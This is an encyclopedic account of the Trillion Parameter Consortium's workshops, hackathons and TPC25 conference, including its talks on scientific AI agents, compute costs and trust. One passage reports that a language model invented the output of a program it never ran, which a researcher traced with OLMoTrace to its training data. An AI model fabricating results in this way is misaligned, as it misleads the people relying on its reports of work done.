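# The Trillion Parameter Consortium's annual meetings and regional workshops since 2024

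## What the consortium is and why it holds meetings

The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) is an international group of national laboratories, supercomputing centres, universities and technology companies that build and use large AI models for science. Its name refers to the size of model its founders had in mind. A parameter is an adjustable number that a model learns in training, and in 2023 only the largest commercial systems came near a trillion of them. Members do much of their shared work online, on Slack and in working groups on subjects such as training data or model evaluation. Since 2024 they have also met in person, at regional workshops and hackathons and at two all-hands conferences, TPC25 in San Jose and TPC26 in Baltimore.

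### Why the laboratories pooled their effort

The consortium held its first workshop in August 2023 at Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory near Chicago (Martin, *ALCF Resources and Argonne Initiatives in AI for Science*, 2024). It launched publicly on 10 November 2023. The SCI Institute's copy of the launch announcement, *TPC Announced with Founding Partners*, gives the founders' three aims: to build an open community of researchers who work on large generative models for science, to start projects and coordinate them voluntarily so that groups do not repeat one another's work, and to create a worldwide network of expertise and computing resources. Another copy, the Trillion Parameter Consortium's *New International Consortium Formed to Create Trustworthy and Reliable Generative AI Models* (2023), lists 59 founding partners, including most of the large US national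 laboratories, supercomputing centres in Europe, Japan and Australia, and chip companies such as NVIDIA, Intel and AMD.

The founders argued for joining forces mainly because of the amount of computing that training requires, which they estimated in *Generative AI for Science*, the slides for one of the Trillion Parameter Consortium's first workshops. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. The presenters assumed one month on Aurora, Argonne's exascale supercomputer. At 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for two million seconds, Aurora could perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a trillion-parameter model on between six and seven trillion tokens. But they hoped to start from a corpus of about 30 trillion tokens. By the same formula, a single pass through it would occupy Aurora for more than 100 days without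 a break.

The presenters expected a month of machine time to take three or four calendar months, and three months to take nine, with staff watching the run around the clock. Other developers' largest models had crashed 10 to 30 times during training. Evaluation and later refinement might add another 30 per cent to the computing required. Scientists from any field compete for time on Aurora through peer-reviewed proposals, so training one language model there leaves less time for other research.

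The founders also wanted to combine general text and code with material from biology, chemistry, physics and climate science, at one to five trillion tokens for each group of scientific fields. Much of the scientific material consists of gene sequences, tables, images and time series, and specialists in each field have to convert it into a form a language model can learn from. No single laboratory has specialists in all of these fields. The founders therefore treated work such as data preparation as a common effort, while individual centres would build models under their own names, such as Argonne's AuroraGPT. TPC's role was to help these projects share what they could.

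The founders also wanted models that outside scientists could inspect. In 2023 the most capable systems belonged to private companies, which tend to keep their data, methods and model weights secret. TPC's models were meant to be open and to give reproducible results. They were also meant to explain their reasoning and, where a task required it, obey known physical laws. The founders recognized that releasing models openly creates a safety risk, because anyone can download and misuse them. They wanted a formal process for testing models before any release, but had not yet written one.

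### Who runs it

When those first slides were presented, TPC had no website, executive committee or steering committee; the presenters listed all three as things to set up. In October 2024 Martin still described it as an "informal, virtual consortium". The fullest account of the structure that followed is BigDATAwire's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower* (2025). BigDATAwire is not a disinterested source, because its owner, the publisher Tabor Communications (2025), announced on the day the article appeared that it would produce and promote TPC25. But its closeness to the organisers is an advantage in reporting who sits on which committee.

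An executive committee of three sets strategy, shapes policy and oversees the admission of member organisations. Its members are Rick Stevens of Argonne, Mateo Valero of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and Satoshi Matsuoka of RIKEN, the Japanese research institute. BigDATAwire describes them as the directors of the three founding organisations, but only Valero heads his whole organisation. Stevens is an associate laboratory director at Argonne, and Matsuoka heads RIKEN's centre for computational science. The launch announcement lists 59 founding partners, including these three organisations.

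Below the committee, a planning and strategy team keeps the calendar, proposes new working groups and helps organise and host conferences, hackathons and tutorials. A technical steering group sets goals for the working groups, checks their progress, looks for duplicated work and plans hackathons and workshops. Initial terms last about 12 to 18 months, so that new people can take over. Charlie Catlett, a computer scientist at Argonne and the University of Chicago, is executive director.

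### How many members it has

Published figures for the size of TPC vary considerably, even within one document, mainly because they count different things. Organisations become members by applying, while individuals, at least in the early figures, counted as participants if they joined the consortium's Slack workspace. The most recent figures come from the Trillion Parameter Consortium's *Accelerating AI for Science and Engineering At Scale*, slides the organisers used in May 2026 to promote TPC26.

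| Date | Organisations | Individuals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 59 founding partners | no figure | Trillion Parameter Consortium |
| Soon after the launch | nearly 70 | over 500 on Slack | SCI Institute |
| June 2024 | 81 on the member list | no figure | Martin |
| October 2024 | no new figure | over 1,000 on Slack | Martin |
| March 2025 | 82 active members | over 1,400 participants | Tabor Communications |
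| May 2026 | "over 100", with 89 on the list | 2,000 participants | Trillion Parameter Consortium |

In its March 2025 release, Tabor Communications reported 82 active member organisations and participants from over 100 organisations. Both figures can be right if some participants work at organisations that have not joined. That is probably also why the May 2026 slides give "over 100" on one page and list 89 names on the next. BigDATAwire's article gives over 1,400 participants in one paragraph and over 1,200 in another. The lower number looks like an older count that nobody updated.

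The number of member organisations has barely changed since mid-2024, while the number of individuals has roughly doubled. TPC seems to have signed up most of the big public computing centres at the start and to have grown since then mainly by adding individuals. By March 2025 its members included the operators of nine of the ten fastest supercomputers on the Top500 list. The organisers say they have run no real recruitment campaign. It is unclear how many of the 2,000 individuals are active, because the Slack tally includes people who signed up once and never came back, and the organisers have not published a count of those who regularly take part in a working group.

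### Four kinds of event

TPC tries to bring together people who usually attend different conferences. SCA24's *Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC)*, the programme for TPC's sessions at the SupercomputingAsia conference in Sydney in February 2024, lists three groups: people who develop AI methods, people who design and build computing systems, and people who will use the resulting AI in science, engineering or medicine. A chemist with a good data set may never meet an engineer who knows how to train a model on 10,000 processors. Catlett made a similar argument for TPC25. In his view, AI for science concerns every scientist, though meetings for the users of one machine or software package are also valuable.

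The all-hands conference is for everybody. The plan that Martin presented in October 2024 was for a four-day conference once or twice a year. The first day would be only for active teams, who would hold work sessions. These sessions would continue on the second day, alongside tutorials for newcomers. The last two days would have plenary talks and breakout sessions, which are parallel meetings usually run by working groups. In practice, the conference has taken place once a year.

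Regional workshops serve a similar purpose for members in one part of the world, and a local centre acts as host or partner. They introduce the consortium to nearby institutions and let working groups meet without flying to the United States.

TPC has used the word "hackathon" for two different kinds of event. The one in Sydney was meant to teach participants how to choose a model and fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower body of material) for scientific data. It took one morning, with 45 minutes for an introduction and project pitches, 30 minutes to form teams and 90 minutes of coding. The hackathons in Martin's plan of October 2024 are smaller and more ambitious. They run for several days, roughly once a quarter and by invitation only, and each is for concrete projects that need more than one group to succeed. Martin listed the first for Argonne that month and a second for Helsinki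 in May 2025.

The remaining kind of meeting is a session at another organization's conference, which costs little to arrange and reaches people who have never heard of TPC. The consortium has held such sessions at ISC, the large European supercomputing conference in Hamburg. For a four-hour workshop there in May 2024, the Trillion Parameter Consortium (2024) promised an overview of the areas where new collaborators could contribute and aimed a quarter of the content at beginners. ISC (2026) scheduled a third TPC workshop for June 2026, with no beginner content, on the narrower subject of the mismatch between the largest AI models and the supercomputers that have to run them.

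SC, the main American supercomputing conference, takes place every November. At SC24, TPC held a half-day workshop on generative AI for science and engineering. Argonne National Laboratory's *Generative AI Models for Science* repeated the founders' argument to justify the workshop, that training such models often takes more resources than a single organisation has. The speakers were Stevens, Catlett and Valerie Taylor of Argonne, with colleagues from Canada, Japan and Spain. *Frontiers in Generative AI for HPC Science and Engineering*, a description of the successor workshop at SC25 by Catlett, Gagliardi and colleagues, reports that the SC24 workshop received 33 submissions, had room for 13, and drew nearly 200 people.

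That successor lasted a full day. Aula-Blasco's *Workshop Welcome and Overview* was to open it with an introduction to TPC and the ways to join. SC25's *Workshops Archive* lists twelve research talks after that. Judging by their titles, at least five were about AI agents, systems that use tools to plan and carry out several steps. These agents were for power grids, earthquake simulations, catalysis experiments, particle accelerators and code tuning. Only one talk was clearly about training a large model, on Cerebras-style processors the size of a silicon wafer. According to SC25's *An Update on TPC-Coordinated Global Collaborative Projects*, the last session was to include a discussion of the joint projects that would drive hackathons in 2026, so the workshop also helped recruit for the invitation-only events.

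Both the field and the case for a consortium had changed since 2023. Catlett and colleagues wrote that still only a few organisations can train a state-of-the-art model from scratch, but that fine-tuning and better training methods had opened the field to many more, and that costs were falling dramatically. This weakens the founders' first argument for a consortium, since a laboratory that adapts an existing model does not need months on an exascale machine. Their other arguments still hold, because somebody has to prepare the scientific data and test whether a model reasons soundly about chemistry or climate. Catlett and colleagues singled out that kind of evaluation as critical if scientists are to trust AI.

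### How the annual meetings are numbered

The numbers in TPC25 and TPC26 refer to the year, as in the names of supercomputing conferences. TPC25 was the first of the series. Tabor Communications called it the consortium's "first large-scale all-hands meeting" in March 2025, and the organisers described TPC26 as the second in their slides of May 2026. Argonne National Laboratory's guide to TPC26 also states that the conference began in 2025.

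Searches find no annual meeting called TPC24. TPC held sessions in 2024 in Sydney in February, in Hamburg in May and at SC24 in November, but these were part of other organisations' conferences. Its own main gathering that year was the European kick-off workshop in Barcelona in June, which drew over 180 participants from 17 countries. Barcelona could fairly be considered an all-hands meeting, although it wasn't called one. In October 2024 Martin showed a slide, apparently left over from Barcelona, with a proposal for further "all hands" workshops "like this one", and BigDATAwire compared the programme taking shape for TPC25 with Barcelona's. The organisers' phrase "first large-scale" is also compatible with this reading.

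## The regional workshops in Europe and Asia

### The European kick-off in Barcelona

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) held the European kick-off at a hotel in Barcelona from 19 to 21 June 2024. The organisers wanted TPC's working groups to meet in person and more European researchers to join in. BSC's announcement, *European kick-off of the International Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC)* (2024), gives the planned day-by-day programme. It is dated 17 June, two days before the event, so the programme is unlikely to have changed much.

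The first day began with an optional hands-on tutorial on large language models for science and engineering. People who skipped it were to arrive for lunch at 14:00, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's event page. In the opening session, from 15:00 to 17:45, each member of TPC's executive committee gave a talk. Stevens called his "A Vision for AI in Science". Matsuoka spoke about AI for science at RIKEN and elsewhere in Japan, and Valero spoke about AI and computer architectures at BSC.

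The second day was to open with a report by Jérôme Bobin of CEA, the French atomic energy and research agency, on InPEx, an international initiative to prepare for the supercomputers that will follow today's exascale machines. Fabrizio Gagliardi, who coordinated the event and represents BSC at TPC, would then moderate a panel on AI funding with speakers from the EU, the US and Japan, whom the centre did not name. In the announcement, Gagliardi had repeated the founders' argument about the cost of training and listed data sharing, licensing and ethical development as problems to tackle together. A later session was to cover lessons from building large scientific models, with Ian Foster of Argonne and the University of Chicago among the speakers.

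Parallel sessions took up the rest of that day and much of the next morning. The announcement mentions seven subjects: model architecture, bioinformatics, training the community, AI hardware, data workflows, trust evaluation and healthcare. Martin's slides, made four months after the event, list eight working groups that met in Barcelona. The eighth worked on using language models to write scientific software.

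Martin also showed what several of these groups were trying to solve:

- **Model architecture.** Researchers were proposing new designs every week, and each of the main software packages for training supported a different subset of them. The group wanted to find the best combination for a trillion-parameter model on an exascale machine.
- **Trust evaluation.** Developers of general-purpose models already had standard tests of skill and trustworthiness, but very few of these tests concerned science.
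- **Bioinformatics.** The group planned to build shared data sets from which members could make tests for biological models, and to agree on how to share the models themselves.
- **Scientific software.** Generative AI wrote poor scientific code. The group's leaders blamed a shortage of examples to train on and users' inexperience in phrasing their requests.

The closing session on 21 June was about trustworthy and responsible AI. The announced speakers included Mikel Rodriguez of Google DeepMind and Bo Li of the University of Chicago, a co-leader of TPC's group on evaluating skills, safety and trust.

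Accounts written after the meeting give little detail. The *BSC-CNS Newsletter July 2024* (2024), published by the host, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, confirms in two sentences that the meeting took place. These mostly repeat the announcement and give neither attendance nor results. The figure of over 180 participants from 17 countries comes from Martin's slides, where it appears next to a link to the Barcelona agenda. There is no breakdown by country, so it is unclear how many participants were the European newcomers the organisers had hoped for.

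INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, formalised its membership at the meeting and became the first Portuguese organisation in the consortium. It gave a presentation on training a diverse community for AI in science, and reported that AuroraGPT, Argonne's model project, was also presented. INESC TEC is on the member list in Martin's slides, which is dated 22 June 2024, the day after the workshop closed.

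That list had 14 European research organisations, up from nine at the launch. The Trillion Parameter Consortium's May 2026 list has the same 14, so if the Barcelona workshop widened European participation after June 2024, it did so by attracting individuals.

### Three workshops in Hamburg

Five weeks before Barcelona, TPC held a workshop at ISC in Hamburg. It planned further four-hour workshops there for 2025 and 2026. Across the organisers' descriptions, the subject narrowed and the intended audience changed.

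| Date | Theme | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2024 | Large models for science | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 13 June 2025 | Synthetic data and trust | none | 30% | 70% |
| 26 June 2026 | The fit between frontier models and supercomputers | none | 70% | 30% |

The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) was still introducing itself in 2024. The first half of that year's workshop covered very large AI models, supercomputing and the consortium itself, and the second half covered examples of open collaboration and ways to train more people. The conference programme had listed all three members of TPC's executive committee, Stevens, Matsuoka and Valero, but Martin's later list of eight speakers includes only Stevens from the committee. It instead includes Torsten Hoefler of ETH Zürich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, and Alexandra Kourfali of the EuroHPC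 Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together.

The 2025 workshop focused on synthetic data, which a program generates, often with another AI model, to train or test a model. Synthetic data can fill gaps where real measurements or texts are scarce, but a model trained on them can inherit the generator's mistakes. In ISC's *Trillion Parameter Consortium Workshop* (2025), the organisers said the programme would cover how supercomputers could produce and check such data at scale. They also wanted the methods to work for researchers in many languages and for groups with less access to computing.

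By 2026 the organisers were worried about whether supercomputers could handle large training runs. Most scientific centres divide their machines among many users, whose jobs wait in a queue, while a large training run needs thousands of processors for weeks without interruption. The workshop that ISC scheduled for June 2026 was about how job schedulers, storage, networks and software would have to change to make such runs reliable. The programme still included synthetic data and multilingual work, as examples of what the machines must handle. The organisers also proposed to discuss using AI to write and tune code for supercomputers or to simulate their workload.

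This progression makes sense for a group that includes the operators of most of the largest machines. In 2024, newcomers could learn why scientists might want a trillion-parameter model. Two years later, the audience was expected to know that, and the question was whether a public supercomputer could run one. The ISC listings describe plans and give no attendance or results for any of the three.

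### European money for taking part

In March 2025 EuroHPC JU opened a call for proposals to work with TPC. It offered up to €1.5 million and set a deadline of 4 June, according to AIwire's *Trillion Parameter Consortium* (2025). The winner was to coordinate European representation in TPC's governance, help Europeans take part in its technical work and write research roadmaps. EuroHPC JU would cover all the costs of a single proposal and considered three years a suitable length, according to *International Collaboration on AI Factories and HPC-AI* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

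The project it chose, EuroTPC, started on 1 May 2026 and is due to run until 30 April 2029. BSC leads it. The other partners are CSC in Finland, CINECA in Italy, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany (through its parent body, the Bavarian Academy of Sciences) and the French company Neovia Innovation. All but Neovia were founding partners of TPC. The EU contributes €1,498,875, which the EuroHPC JU project page lists as the whole budget.

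EuroHPC JU's *New EuroHPC Project to Strengthen Europe's Role in AI for Science* (2026) says that EuroTPC would help Europe develop very large AI models that scientists can trust. EuroTPC's budget is about €500,000 a year, or €100,000 for each partner if they split it evenly. That is enough for a few staff and some events, but far too small for EuroTPC to build such a model itself. The four work packages listed on CORDIS cover management, support for TPC's governance and research, events and outreach, and dissemination, and none is for training a model.

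The funding will mainly pay for coordination. The partners plan to open a TPC office in Europe as a central contact point for European members. The press release of May 2026 still described the office as planned. The partners will also set up advisory boards with experts from EuroHPC's supercomputing centres and its AI Factories, which help companies and researchers use those centres for AI. In coordination with InPEx, they will write a European roadmap with milestones, investment needs and policy measures. CSC's *EuroTPC* describes the Finnish centre's role as leading the work on EU representation and contributing to the roadmap.

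Europe was already represented on TPC's executive committee by Valero, but he represents one Spanish centre, and the call was for somebody to speak for the EU as a whole. The project also aims to bring in as many member states as possible. The European research organisations on the May 2026 list come from only seven of the EU's 27 countries, plus Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

BSC hosted the Barcelona meeting and won the call, but none of the official documents describes the call as a result of the meeting. CORDIS records only that European partners had contributed to TPC since its inception. EuroHPC JU also knew of the consortium before Barcelona, as Kourfali's place among the Hamburg speakers shows. The kick-off may have helped BSC find partners for its proposal, but there is no direct evidence of this.

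### Sydney, February 2024

TPC's regional meetings began on 19 February 2024, four months before the Barcelona meeting, with a full-day tutorial at the SupercomputingAsia conference in Sydney. The sessions introduced foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks), then showed how to use an existing one and, in a practical exercise, how to adapt it to scientific data. A short hackathon on fine-tuning followed the next morning.

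On the third morning, participants could choose between discussions of data, model architecture and federated learning, according to SCA24. Federated learning lets several institutions train one model without handing over their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends only the resulting model to a central server, which combines the copies. This would suit hospitals or laboratories with confidential results. The session leaders, from Argonne and RIKEN, saw several obstacles to training large language models this way, including the differences between computing centres' machines and the lack of a standard way to schedule training across them. Stevens was scheduled to give a keynote in the afternoon, followed by a group discussion.

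The data and architecture discussions continued as working groups. Martin's October descriptions of them repeat the Sydney programme almost word for word. None of the eight groups that met in Barcelona was about federated learning.

Six of the nine people on the Sydney programme committee worked at American laboratories, two at Australian institutions and one in Japan, so the programme was largely American. A participating group at the University of Illinois Chicago (2024) posted a picture of the tutorial's attendees, so at least the tutorial took place. No head count is available for any of the three days.

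### Kobe and Singapore, March 2025

Martin's slides of October 2024 included a plan for an event in Japan in early 2025, jointly with InPEx. A TPC hackathon followed at RIKEN's Center for Computational Science in Kobe from 5 to 7 March, but RIKEN's report on it does not mention InPEx. In its public notice, *TPC Winter 2025 Hackathon* (2025), the center required only that participants be researchers, which sounds more open than the invitation-only sessions Martin had described.

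The first day combined a tutorial with a tour of Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer that was the world's fastest from 2020 to 2022. Over the next two days, participants worked in three groups: one on evaluating scientific skills and safety, one on model architecture, and one on problems from the life sciences. RIKEN called the event the first TPC hackathon in Japan and reported "nearly 60" participants.

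In *Notes from the March 2025 TPC Hackathon*, Drozd (2025), a research scientist at RIKEN, gave a final head count of 65, with a breakdown by institution that adds up to that total. The two head counts may differ because one includes staff or people who registered but did not come. RIKEN accounted for 24 of the 65, Argonne for 11 and BSC for seven, so nearly two thirds came from the three organisations that founded TPC. Apart from the Japanese participants, only three came from institutions in the region, one from Yonsei University in South Korea and two from Australia.

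Drozd's slides are also the only account of what people did there. Participants wanted to try DeepSeek V3, a large, newly released Chinese open-weight model. RIKEN had the computers to run it but could not easily give outsiders access at short notice. SambaNova, an American chip company and TPC member, offered its commercial cloud service. Participants used language models to extract biomedical data from text and to collect chains of reasoning for later use. They also experimented with using one model to judge another's solutions to mathematics problems. Drozd praised the service at a SambaNova event, so the praise deserves some caution. The access problem is more believable because it does not flatter RIKEN, Drozd's employer. It also shows a practical limit on pooling resources, because guests may have no account on the host's supercomputer even when they are on site.

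Neither RIKEN nor Drozd mentions a published product from the Kobe hackathon. RIKEN reported that some teams planned to continue working together, and it hoped that more people from Japan would take part in future events. Five of the organisations that sent people to Kobe, including Yonsei and two Japanese companies, were not TPC members, and none was on the May 2026 list. The 15 research organisations from Asia and the Pacific on that list are the same as in June 2024, although one has a new name.

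TPC scheduled a workshop for 10 March, three days after Kobe, at SupercomputingAsia 2025 in Singapore. Its chairs were Jens Domke and Mohamed Wahib, both of RIKEN. Domke (2024), in *TPC Workshop @SC-Asia*, invited two-page abstracts on any research connected with TPC, with preference for work in progress. Authors had 12 days to submit, and those selected would give very short "lightning" talks. There were to be no formal proceedings, so that authors could later publish the same work elsewhere.

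*March 2025 NewsBytes* (2025), from the national supercomputing centre NSCC Singapore, reported that the conference as a whole drew over 1,500 delegates from 16 countries and called it the largest in the series. Catlett gave a keynote there on international collaboration in AI for science and engineering. Neither NSCC Singapore nor RIKEN, which had a booth at the conference, mentions the TPC workshop in its report. The call for abstracts shows only what the workshop's chairs intended, and the delegate count doesn't show how many people attended the talks.

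The Sydney event was TPC's first in the region, and Kobe hosted the first TPC hackathon in Japan. The organisers called neither one an Asian kick-off, and searches find no other TPC event with that title. They next planned a more ambitious series of quarterly hackathons on consortium-wide projects, to begin in Osaka in January 2026, according to the Trillion Parameter Consortium's *TPC Breakout Descriptions* (2025).

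## The 2025 all-hands meeting in San Jose and its follow-up

TPC25 took place at a hotel in San Jose from 28 to 31 July 2025. BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Provides Glimpse at Future of AI-Powered Science* (2025) reports that 350 people attended, about twice as many as at the Barcelona kick-off a year earlier. Tabor Communications, which produced the conference, publishes both BigDATAwire and AIwire, which supplied most of the coverage. AIwire lists nine related articles, including five session reports. The reports quote speakers at length, so they are more useful for understanding the speakers' arguments than for judging how well the meeting went.

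BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Preview* (2025) describes a plan for a day and a half of tutorials and a hackathon, followed by plenary talks and 30 afternoon breakout slots in six rooms over five time blocks. Most breakout sessions were to last 90 minutes, starting with four to six very short talks and then moving to discussion. Even if all 350 people had gone to the breakouts, each room would have averaged fewer than 60, small enough for a working discussion. The life sciences had three sessions, on cancer, AI agents in biology and foundation models for biology. Other groups planned to discuss AI's energy use at supercomputing centres and a foundation model of the electricity distribution grid. The organisers expected several of the informal meetings to become permanent working groups.

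More than 130 people came to the opening of the hackathon and tutorials on the Monday, according to AIwire's *Agentic AI Sets the Tone at TPC25's Hackathon and Tutorial Plenary Session* (2025). Both were about building AI agents for science. The hackathon planned for teams of three, mixing newcomers and experienced developers, to build something simple, such as an agent that looks up a paper by its identifier. The schedule had six sessions, from the basics to a final demonstration, with mentors from Argonne, Berkeley Lab and the sponsors. The organisers expected participants to share their results with the group, but no public list of the finished agents seems to exist.

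Vivek Natarajan of Google DeepMind gave the opening keynote, on AI co-scientist, a system in which several agents built on one Gemini model share the work of finding a hypothesis. One agent reads recent papers and proposes extensions, another stages debates to test the assumptions, and a third checks claims against data. A ranking agent then runs a tournament among the ideas, and another reworks the promising ones. Natarajan reported that the system had proposed three existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia. Only one of them strongly inhibited tumours in cell tests. In two days the system also closely reproduced an unpublished finding on antimicrobial resistance from Imperial College London. The study's lead researcher asked Google whether it had read his private files.

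### From one giant model to many smaller ones

When Stevens and his colleagues founded TPC, they expected models to reach 20 or 30 trillion parameters by about 2025. That had not happened, and BigDATAwire reported that hopes of a single model making great discoveries had dimmed somewhat. In San Jose, Matsuoka argued that scientists should stop waiting for such a model. He wanted them to use the new reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to combine many models in an ensemble, with different models handling different tasks.

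Matsuoka's argument was mainly about cost. He said that going from one trillion parameters to 20 trillion would take a "several thousand[fold] increase in computational performance", which nobody but Elon Musk could afford. That figure looks too high. By the founders' formula, the computation needed rises 20-fold if only the parameters grow, and 400-fold if the data grow in proportion, as developers usually recommend. The data would have to grow 150-fold for the computation to rise even 3,000-fold. Matsuoka may have been counting something else as well, or speaking loosely.

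His conclusion still holds after the correction. The founders estimated that a trillion-parameter model would take about a month to train on Aurora. A model with 20 trillion parameters would need 400 times as much compute, which would take more than 33 years on the same machine.

The simple formula leaves out mixture-of-experts models, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. The computation needed for training depends mostly on that active part, so the total number of parameters can grow without a matching rise in computation. Stevens mentioned a very large open model in his keynote, though to make a different point. AIwire's *TPC 2025 Session Overview* (2025) reports that he called Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the first open model with a trillion parameters. He saw it as a milestone for TPC, whose founders had imagined open scientific models of that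 size. But a company outside the consortium had built it, and anyone could download it.

Stevens and Ian Foster, his colleague at Argonne, each described a system that would include such models as one component. Stevens's "scientific AI platform" would place large reasoning models on top of knowledge graphs (databases of facts and the links between them), simulation codes, automated laboratories and models for single fields. Foster's system would coordinate agents that form hypotheses, set up and run experiments, and analyse the results. Foster also showed a benchmark on which reasoning models had improved within six months from the level of a PhD holder working outside their own subject to the level of such a person with access to Google.

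Stevens also estimated that giving a scientist an AI assistant that works about a hundred times faster than a person would take two to four GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run. Assistants for 10,000 scientists would therefore need 20,000 to 40,000 GPUs running continuously. Frontier, the exascale supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has about 37,600, according to AIwire's *TPC25 Highlights AI's Expanding Role* (2025). The assistants would thus need between half of Frontier and slightly more than all of it. If each GPU draws about a kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking, they would use 20 to 40 megawatts. That is feasible for a rich country's laboratories, but assistants for the millions of scientists in the world would need far more power.

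BigDATAwire reported before the conference that Stevens would borrow from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose half the time in a chemistry project goes into thinking, reading and coding, and the other half into laboratory work. If an assistant makes the first half 100 times faster and the second stays the same, the project finishes only about twice as fast. If laboratory work takes only a tenth of the time, the project finishes about nine times as fast. This explains why both Stevens and Foster wanted automated laboratories in their designs.

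Foster expected the new methods to require fewer scientists while running many more experiments and simulations. Katie Antypas of the US National Science Foundation said in a panel discussion at the conference that the workforce was the great challenge, and she called for investment in training. These views are compatible if laboratories end up needing fewer people but with different skills, though the reports do not show the two speakers discussing this.

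### Trust, error and human review

Plans to run experiments with agents made the question of trust more pressing. TPC's founders had promised trustworthy models in the title of their launch announcement. But Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs the AI institute at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a founding partner of TPC, rejected the phrase "trustworthy AI". According to AIwire, he argued that ethics and trust are human qualities, and that attributing them to a machine shifts responsibility from its designers to its users.

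Engineers could answer that they only mean "reliable", which they can test, but Baeza-Yates also criticised the usual tests. He wanted developers to measure the consequences of a model's mistakes instead of how often it is right. Two models can both be right 99 times in 100, even if one makes small mistakes and the other occasionally recommends something dangerous. He was especially worried about errors that no human would make, because people are not prepared for them. His example was a driverless car that kept going after hitting a pedestrian.

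Other speakers in the session had tools that address parts of this problem. Prasanna Balaprakash of Oak Ridge described software that scientists can plug into a model to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. In one of his examples, Oak Ridge sends data from a neutron-scattering experiment to Frontier, where 4,000 GPUs process them within seconds. A model predicts the measurement's outcome, so the operators can stop early and give the instrument to somebody else. Balaprakash added that this works as long as the model is good. An overconfident model would lead operators to end experiments too soon, so the uncertainty estimate must also be sound.

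Jiacheng Liu of the Allen Institute for AI presented OLMoTrace, which finds long passages in an answer from a model that also appear word for word in the model's training data, and shows the documents that contain them. The data contain about four trillion tokens in more than three billion documents, too much to scan for each answer, so OLMoTrace finds the longest matches quickly with a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text. Tracing a typical reply takes about 4.5 seconds.

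Liu used the tool to investigate why a model had invented the output of a program it never ran. The training data included dialogues in which a student had done the same, which suggested that the model had learned the behavior from them. A match proves only that a sentence was in the training data. The sentence may be false, and the model may have produced it for another reason. The tool also misses paraphrases, though Liu hoped to add a way to detect them. Because it requires access to all the training data, the tool is a good practical argument for the open models that TPC wants.

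Kyoung-Sook Kim of AIST, a Japanese research institute, spoke about models that interpret maps, satellite images and location data. These models may work well in regions with plenty of data and badly elsewhere, yet governments may use the results to plan roads or direct disaster relief. Kim said there was neither a good definition of fairness for such models nor enough ways to measure it, and pointed to new international standards as a start. This was the least complete of the answers, because engineers cannot correct a bias they have no agreed way to detect.

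Pradeep Dubey of Intel Labs was more worried about losing speed. BigDATAwire's *Our Shared AI Future* (2025) quotes him from a 30 July panel, where he described a conflict between making a model capable and making it trusted. He said human review could handle some problems, but "putting a human in the loop is just going to slow you down". Dubey also regarded hallucination, in which a model produces made-up information, as inherent to AI. He compared it to the person in a meeting whose crazy idea often turns out to be right.

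Dubey is right that human review can limit how fast work gets done. If an agent needs a minute for a task and a person needs an hour to check it, a faster agent saves almost no time. But review is more valuable when a mistake would do more harm. It matters more for choosing a drug than for brainstorming, because a bad choice of drug can waste months of laboratory work, and two of the three leukaemia drugs in Natarajan's example failed. Foster, too, wanted controls in place before institutions spent large sums on letting agents run experiments. A sensible compromise would be to review decisions where a mistake would do a lot of harm and those where the model's output is uncertain. To do this, laboratories would need the kind of estimates Balaprakash described.

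### Six proposals for joint work

TPC's leaders also used the conference to look for projects that the whole consortium could take on. After discussions and an open plenary in San Jose, TPC published six proposals and asked members which they would work on and whether they had better ideas. It planned to develop the proposals at quarterly hackathons, due to begin in Osaka. The last column of the table shows which proposals were on the Osaka programme.

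| Initiative | What members would build | Update scheduled in Osaka |
|---|---|---|
| Data and shared computing | A common collection of scientific training data, with infrastructure for training and fine-tuning | No |
| Open frontier model | A very large open model, trained on those data with many members' computers | Yes |
| Open AI system for science | Reasoning models linked to specialised models, simulators and experiments | Yes, under the name "agentic AI" |
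| Software | Tools for building such models and systems and connecting them to instruments | No |
| Test applications | Scientific and industrial problems on which to try out the first three | Yes |
| Evaluation suite | Open tests of scientific knowledge, reasoning, agentic abilities, safety and security | Yes |

The consortium had clearly not given up on a large model of its own, despite Matsuoka's argument. But the third proposal is closer to what he, Stevens and Foster described in San Jose. It also has a practical advantage, because its builders could start with the best closed commercial models and add an open one later, whereas the open model depends on the shared data.

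Those data may be hard to assemble. On the panel with Dubey, Molly Presley of Hammerspace, a data company and TPC member, said data sets lack common metadata, the labels that record what a data set contains and how it was produced. Genomics researchers label their data quite differently than supercomputing centres or banks do. Presley did not know who should set a standard, but thought a community like TPC probably could.

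### Chicago and Osaka

The first follow-up was a hackathon at the Discovery Partners Institute in Chicago on 25 and 26 September 2025. On the event page, the Trillion Parameter Consortium (2025) offered 50 to 60 free places and asked people to come only if they wanted to help lead one of the joint initiatives, which sounds more like a planning meeting than a coding session. No report of what the participants decided or built has turned up. At SC25 in November, TPC's leaders were due to discuss progress on "organizing and incubating" the initiatives and how they fitted together, so the projects were probably still at an early stage.

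TPC had a room on 27 and 28 January 2026 at the joint SupercomputingAsia and HPC Asia conference in Osaka. SCA/HPCAsia 2026's *Full Program* (2026) lists 23 talks and a panel there, but no hackathon. The first session was scheduled for an hour, with a welcome and updates on four of the six initiatives. Rio Yokota of the Institute of Science Tokyo was to speak on the open model. The other three updates were assigned to Argonne's Franck Cappello (evaluation), Robert Underwood (agentic AI) and Valerie Taylor (applications).

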